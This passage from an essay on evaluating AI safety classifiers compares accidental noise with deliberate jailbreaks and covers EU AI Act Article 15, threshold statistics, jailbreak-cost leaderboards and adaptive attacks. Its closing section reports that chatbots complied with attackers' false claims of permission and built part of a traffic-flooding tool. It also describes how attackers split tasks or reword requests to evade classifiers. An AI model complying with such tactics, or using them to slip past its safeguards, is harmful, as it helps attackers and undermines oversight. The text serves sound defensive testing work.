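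These calculations don't work for an attacker who responds to the classifier, because the attacker's next message depends on what has worked before. Suppose 2% of attackers' messages get through. If a tenth of their messages then use a wording known to work, all of those get through and the overall rate rises to 11.8%, although the classifier has not changed. Once the operator blocks that wording, the rate falls until someone finds another. The original 2% may have been accurate, but only for a particular group of attackers at a particular time. This is why the operators of the commercial guard described earlier retrain it for each new attack technique.

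Noise can also change, as slang develops or a chatbot attracts users who write differently from its first ones. Sabadin and colleagues recommend renewing test sets on a schedule. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that feedback loops can also shift the data, when a system's outputs influence what it later learns from. Harmless users respond to the classifier as well, since someone whose question is wrongly blocked may reword it until it gets through. But they are trying to get around a false alarm, whereas an attacker is searching for harmful inputs that the classifier fails to catch.

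The difference in how error rates change is the strongest reason for separate tests. Testers can use random samples to measure robustness to noise, but for attacks they need to search for inputs that fool the classifier and repeat the search as attack methods change. The difference also gives some support for having a specialist security team, since somebody has to follow new attack methods after the classifier goes into use. The two kinds of robustness are still related, because an attacker can use the errors that typos cause, and correcting one of those errors leaves the attacker with one fewer.

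### Accidental and malicious faults

Engineers drew a similar distinction long before guard models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out a common vocabulary for accidents and attacks. It defines dependability as a system's ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A failure is a departure from correct service, and a fault is the cause of the error that leads to it. If a typo leads a classifier to flag a harmless question, the typo is a fault from outside the system, the wrong label is an error inside it, and the chatbot's refusal to answer is the failure the user sees.

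The taxonomy sorts faults by eight criteria, including whether they come from inside or outside the system and whether a person or nature causes them. It divides the faults people cause mainly by objective. Malicious faults are those someone introduces to do harm, and the rest include slips, bad decisions and the results of incompetence.

Accidental and malicious faults can work in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to cause errors that get around its security. An overheated machine could suffer similar errors without an attack. Either kind of outside fault usually does damage only if the system already has a vulnerability, an internal flaw that lets the fault take effect. WildGuard's reliance on refusal wording is such a flaw, since either a chatbot's own apology or one added by an attacker can trigger it.

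Avizienis and colleagues hold that a specification should state how often and how severely a system may fail, for stated classes of faults and a given environment. A developer can then set different limits for accidents and attacks. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which presents a method for showing that autonomous systems are safe, divides robustness into resistance to malicious attacks and tolerance of natural variation, such as sensor noise. In its example of a system that detects tracks, the risk analysis put the likelihood of a malicious attack at close to zero. The developers could therefore drop the requirement to resist attacks if qualified experts approved their reasoning, but the system still had to tolerate natural variation. A public chatbot's safety classifier could hardly qualify for the same exemption, because stopping people who want harmful answers is part of its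 job.

The engineering tradition thus supports separate goals but offers little reason for separate teams. Avizienis and colleagues describe the dependability and security communities as following "distinct, but convergent paths". Dependability researchers had realized that they needed to address more than accidents, and security researchers more than confidentiality. The taxonomy separates faults by objective but allows both kinds to exploit the same vulnerability, so it does not imply that they are independent.

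### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Paragraph 4, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may arise in the system or its environment, in particular through interaction with people or other systems. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is almost the wording that Gilmer and colleagues use to define an adversarial example.

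Nolte and colleagues interpret paragraph 4 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones, including jailbreaks. On that reading, an accidental typo falls under paragraph 4, while the same misspelling found through a deliberate search falls under paragraph 5.

The division affects how companies show that they comply. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness but does not mention cybersecurity. Under Recital 77, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes in its compliance checklist, some products can also meet the cybersecurity requirements by satisfying a separate EU regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products. That route does not cover robustness, so a company may need different evidence for robustness and for cybersecurity.

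Legal and technical writers differ on how to separate the categories. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attack as separate risks under Article 15. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" in its discussion of the article to mean resistance to deliberate attempts to bypass safeguards, and covers other kinds of robustness elsewhere. Nolte and colleagues object that the Act "artificially splits" cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the Act doesn't define robustness precisely enough. It also notes that an international standard, ISO/IEC 25059, groups adversarial data with invalid data and environmental conditions.

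Article 15 probably does not cover a classifier that screens messages to an ordinary chatbot, because this is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. If an employer used a chatbot to assess job applicants, the whole system would normally be high-risk, and its compliance would depend partly on its safety classifier. A classifier might also count as a safety component of a product that EU safety law regulates, for example if it filtered what a talking toy could say to a child. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Nolte and colleagues note that these rules require the models to resist attacks but not to withstand accidental errors.

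The requirements in Article 15 do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, points out that these dates are fixed even if the technical standards are not ready by then.

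The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. These criteria don't apply to accidental typos. The goals include disrupting a service as well as making a model give wrong outputs, so the taxonomy can cover false alarms that an attacker causes on purpose. Testers can use its terms to write a threat model, but it can't show whether fixing errors under noise would also stop some of those attacks.

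The law supports separate goals and separate evidence that a company has met them, which will often mean separate tests. Article 15 does not require separate teams or imply that the two properties are independent. One measure can serve both paragraphs. For example, Pruthi and colleagues' spelling corrector repaired most random typos and also restored much of BERT's accuracy against typos chosen to fool it.

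## What should a safety classifier be tested against?

No single test covers both noise robustness and attack robustness, so testers need several. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work, because if the classifier fails it, testers may be able to skip the rest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean harmful and harmless messages | The classifier works on ordinary text like the test messages | Whether it relies on wording that a typo or an attacker could change |
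| 2. The same messages with realistic noise | Errors are uncommon under that kind of noise | Other kinds of noise, and rare errors that an attacker could look for |
| 3. The worst of k natural variants of each message | Someone who rewords a message k times without guidance seldom gets it through | More tries, or tries guided by the classifier's responses |
| 4. Held-out attacks, which the developers kept out of training | The classifier withstands these known methods | Attacks adjusted to this classifier |
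| 5. Adaptive attacks with a stated budget | These attackers failed within this budget | Better attackers and larger budgets |

### One threshold for every test

A classifier can avoid every miss by flagging everything, as some Granite Guardian models nearly did with heavily altered text. Testers should therefore choose an acceptable false positive rate, find the threshold that gives this rate on ordinary harmless messages, and keep that threshold for all five tests. It is then fair to compare two classifiers' false negative rates, because both wrongly flag the same share of ordinary messages.

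The choice of rate has a large effect. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports results for one guard model at several thresholds set using real conversations with ChatGPT. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about stabbing a balloon.

| | 0.1% of real chats flagged | 1% flagged | 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught, average of 24 test sets | 5% | 44% | 65% |
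| Indirectly worded harmful requests caught | 0% | 24% | 68% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 0% | 0.4% | 11.2% |

A detection rate of 65% means little unless the tester also reports the false positive rate, such as 10% of ordinary chats flagged. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) warns that average accuracy measures often don't show how a detector performs at the very low false positive rates that many deployed systems require.

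Guards that flag the same share of ordinary chats can still differ on difficult harmless messages. Two retrained versions of the same guard, both set to flag 1% of real chats, flagged 9.4% and 4.8% of the XSTest prompts. Testers therefore need difficult harmless messages as well as typical ones.

The threshold also depends on which harmless messages the tester uses to set it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detectors at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, setting the threshold once on 200 curated prompts and once on prompts from real users. It then reports each threshold's false positive rate on new messages. This check is necessary even when the new messages are of the same type, because 1% of 200 prompts is two, and two false alarms in 200 are compatible with a true rate between 0.1% and 3.6%.

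A change in the type of message can do more damage. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity check on the replies of two AI models. The chosen threshold gave no false alarms in 192 harmless cases for either model. On harmless tasks with new templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. Chance cannot explain this, since no false alarms in 192 cases would normally imply a true rate below about 1.5%. The stricter threshold also reduced correct detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. Testers should thus report both the false positive rate they aimed for and the rate they observe in each test.

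### How many messages are enough?

Suppose a classifier catches all of 100 harmful prompts drawn at random. If its true miss rate were p, it would catch all 100 with probability (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the test rules out miss rates above 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For n prompts with no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

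Few test sets are that large. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring make it hard to tell which attacks and defences work. The usual sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often test only some of the prompts. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 42% to 58%. Two classifiers with miss rates of 50% and 60% on separate sets of this size could be equally good.

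Small differences in set-up add to the uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the search for added tokens, against one chatbot using several reasonable implementations. GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the prompt template and the model's numerical precision. A report on a classifier should include these details, because a guard model's output also depends on its template.

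They also present the case for small test sets, which are cheaper and let researchers try ideas faster. Attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. Small test sets are better for showing that a classifier fails than for showing that it passes. If an attack gets 45 of 50 harmful prompts past the classifier, that is enough to reject it. If none gets through, the attack's true success rate could still be almost 6%.

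A noise test is more precise when it uses the same messages with and without noise. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 1,000 clean harmful messages and 70 of 1,000 noisy ones. If these were two separate sets of messages, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 4.1, so it could be due to chance. If they were the same messages, and noise caused 30 new misses and removed 10 old ones, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 3.2 points, which is good evidence that noise increases misses.

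Testers should take the noise from real messages where possible, including dialect spelling and scanned text, and apply it to harmless messages too. Beyer and colleagues complain that most test prompts are short, repetitive and in English, and call for more variety in length and grammatical style.

### Counting the tries

A test with one random variant per message says little about someone who can send many. Suppose every random variant of a harmful message has a 0.1% chance of getting past the classifier:

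chance that a tester sees a failure in 100 variants = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

chance that an attacker succeeds within 1,000 tries = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The tester will probably record a pass even though the attacker will probably get through. It takes about 3,000 variants of the message to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. These figures assume the variants are independent and all messages are equally vulnerable. If 0.1% is an average over messages that differ in vulnerability, the overall success rate will be below 63%.

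Jones and colleagues describe a similar gap in scale. Tests of language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. So a failure too rare to appear in a test can still happen regularly in use.

Beyer and colleagues complain that researchers often fail to distinguish attacks that get one try from attacks that get many. Some methods prepare a single prompt and test it once, while others send prompts until one works and count the whole series as one success. If the number of messages matters, an attack that succeeds 20% of the time with one try is much stronger than one that needs many tries to reach the same rate. Sending many similar prompts may also alert the provider.

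Scoring errors also inflate the measured success of an attack more when it makes many tries. Suppose the automatic judge wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of reporting at least one false success in 100 failed attempts. Testing a classifier on its own avoids part of this problem, because its verdict can be read directly. But somebody still has to check that each variant it labels safe is a harmful request.

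A report on the third test should therefore give the miss rate for several values of k, such as 1, 10 and 100, and explain how the tester produced the variants. Readers can then pick the value closest to the number of variants an attacker could try.

### What a break costs

Robustness can also be expressed as a price. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a ranking by price in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots and their safeguards on requests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons. They combined 67 common jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of the five domains.

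| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

To save money, each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain and dropped from that domain if it worked on fewer than half. Those that remained were tried on 24 requests, and those that passed again were tried on all 72.

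A more careful calculation, which allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, puts the cost for Grok at $102 to $206 in four of the domains. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. The full report does not support this, because a jailbreak needs to work in only one domain to count as universal, and none of the universal jailbreaks found against Grok 4.5 worked in biology.

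For the two models that withstood the attacks, the $14,200 figure is a statistical lower limit. It comes from the same rule as the limit of 3% after 100 clean results, so it partly reflects how much testing Timm and colleagues did. Ten times as many failed attacks would have raised it roughly tenfold. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Since the techniques can form over 100 million combinations, as many as roughly 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks.

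The automatic scoring also missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people checked. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the bar. The true numbers of universal jailbreaks are therefore probably higher than the table shows.

Random search found the same weak areas in the safeguards as the expert did, but it greatly understated how weak they were. Across ten pairings of a model (Grok or Gemini) with a domain, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. However, an expert attack was 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok, and 26 times as likely against Gemini.

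### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

All of these attacks were static, meaning the attacker fixed them in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt in response to the target, because running them on so many combinations would have taken too many resources.

Defences often do far worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Nasr and colleagues adapted general search methods to each defence and raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Two defences that change the instructions given to the chatbot had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but an automated search got past both more than 95% of the time.

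*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On one model, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%, averaged over several defences. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. But the researchers tested the static attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. This selection may explain some of the gap.

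*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used the same 7,826 harmful requests for static and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. The table shows the success rates.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises, such as encoding the text | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
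| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Adaptive search over many rewordings | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

The table mixes two ways of counting that Beyer and colleagues want to keep separate. The rate for disguises counts six versions of each request as separate attempts, while the rate for adaptive search counts a series of prompts as one. Even if no request had succeeded under more than one disguise, at least one of the six would have worked on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. Adaptive search's success rate was still at least 8 times as high against Opus 4.8 and 23 times as high against Fable 5.

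Adaptation is only part of the reason. Just over half of the search's successes against Fable 5 came at its first step, and one persuasive rewording did nearly as well as the full search against Fable 5.1. A fixed set of only codes and disguises would have missed these weaknesses, but one with varied, persuasive wording would have caught many of them. Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the other two, so its higher rates may not be entirely due to weaker safeguards.

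Fable 5 did very well against fixed attacks in both studies, but adaptive search still got harmful answers to 5% of Franco's requests. These results are compatible because Franco counted success on a single request, while Timm and colleagues counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in a domain. Franco's requests also covered many milder topics. In cybersecurity, which both studies tested, the adaptive search succeeded against Fable 5 on 0.6% of requests.

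### How large should the attacker's budget be?

Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day should not count as secure.

Beyer and colleagues instead ask researchers to compare attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) explains why a limit on queries is not enough. Queries vary widely in how much computation they require, so two defences that withstand the same number of queries can take vastly different amounts of computation to break. Using larger models made computation-heavy attacks based on a model's internals much harder, but gave little protection against templates that require little computation.

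Nasr and colleagues' standard suits a claim that a defence is secure in general, but a company approving a classifier for a particular service has to stop searching for attacks at some point, and it may be able to limit real attackers through bans or charges. The company should state how many queries, how much computing power and how many hours of expert work its test attackers had, and whether they could see scores or only verdicts. If they fail on 100 randomly chosen requests, the 3% limit applies only to those attackers with that budget.

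The attackers' skill also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a public contest in November 2026, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. They succeeded on 2.8% of attempts, with rates for individual models from 0.3% to 11.4%. Someone with a 2.8% chance on every attempt would have about an even chance of succeeding within 25 attempts. Participants averaged over 1,200 attempts each, yet 74% never succeeded. Many may have given up early, but differences in skill probably also contributed. A failed attack by a few inexperienced people is therefore weak evidence of security.

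### What a failure under noise shows

If a classifier labels a harmful message safe in a noise test, the tester has found an input that an attacker could use. If random typos get a message through with probability p, an attacker who knows nothing about the classifier can expect to succeed after about 1/p tries. The noise test therefore gives an upper limit on the average number of tries an attacker needs.

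Passing a noise test doesn't guarantee any minimum level of attack robustness. The classifier may still have errors that random noise almost never triggers but a search finds quickly, as with the misspelling that needed exactly two wrong letters. Timm and colleagues reason similarly that a model that fails their standard lacks the best available protection, but one that meets it may still be insecure.

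Passing a noise test is some evidence that a classifier is secure, because if a failure makes insecurity more likely, a pass must make it at least slightly less likely. Suppose, to use made-up but plausible numbers, that 90% of classifiers are insecure, and that the test fails 40% of the insecure ones and 5% of the secure ones. After a failure, the probability that a classifier is insecure rises from 90% to 99%. After a pass, it falls only to 85%, so a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. Ford and colleagues relied on this difference when they used noise to expose image defences that did not work.

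One objection is that attackers cannot exploit every failure under noise. Some failures are false alarms, and in others the noise may have garbled the request so badly that the chatbot cannot parse it either. These are good reasons to count only misses in which the request still works on the chatbot.

Other failures may be too rare to be worth an attacker's time. If typos get a message past the classifier once in 100,000 tries and each try costs one cent, a success costs about $1,000 on average. If the provider closes an account after 100 blocked messages, the attacker also needs around 1,000 accounts. That would deter many people who want a single answer.

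The protection then comes largely from the price and the bans, and it disappears if the attacker can run a copy of the guard model on their own hardware. It also weakens when many people try. Ten thousand people with ten tries each make 100,000 tries in total, and anyone who succeeds can share the wording. Rarity is a reason to treat a failure as less urgent, provided that the threat model specifies what stops attackers from making more tries.

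### What real attackers type

Tests should also reflect what attackers do in practice. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt logs that criminals and other hackers had left behind while using AI tools. The analysis found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, users claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some claimed to own the equipment they were targeting or described the work as a security competition. Others split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts or replaced suspicious verbs with neutral ones.

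These methods are closer to paraphrase than to the strings of odd characters in many attack benchmarks. This is a reason to include plausible false claims and neutral wording in the third and fourth tests, since a benchmark of codes and ciphers would omit them. The harmless half of the test should include the same claims, because real system administrators also say that they own their servers. A classifier would block these administrators if it flagged every such claim, and would let attackers through if it accepted them all.

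Splitting a task creates a different problem, since each message may deserve the label "safe" when read alone. Tests of single messages cannot reveal this weakness, so testers need whole conversations, and sometimes several sessions from the same user, if the classifier can read them. In one of Talos's cases, a model began to object to a tool for flooding websites with traffic only after it had built the basic version. The test should therefore record whether and how early the classifier intervenes.

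Adaptive tests are still necessary despite Talos's findings. The logs come from people who made mistakes, and more careful attackers may use other methods. Attackers also have little reason to try anything elaborate while a simple claim works. One person in the logs switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, so a stronger classifier may drive some attackers to other models. Those who stay will have to look for wording that gets past the classifier, and only the fifth test measures how long that takes.
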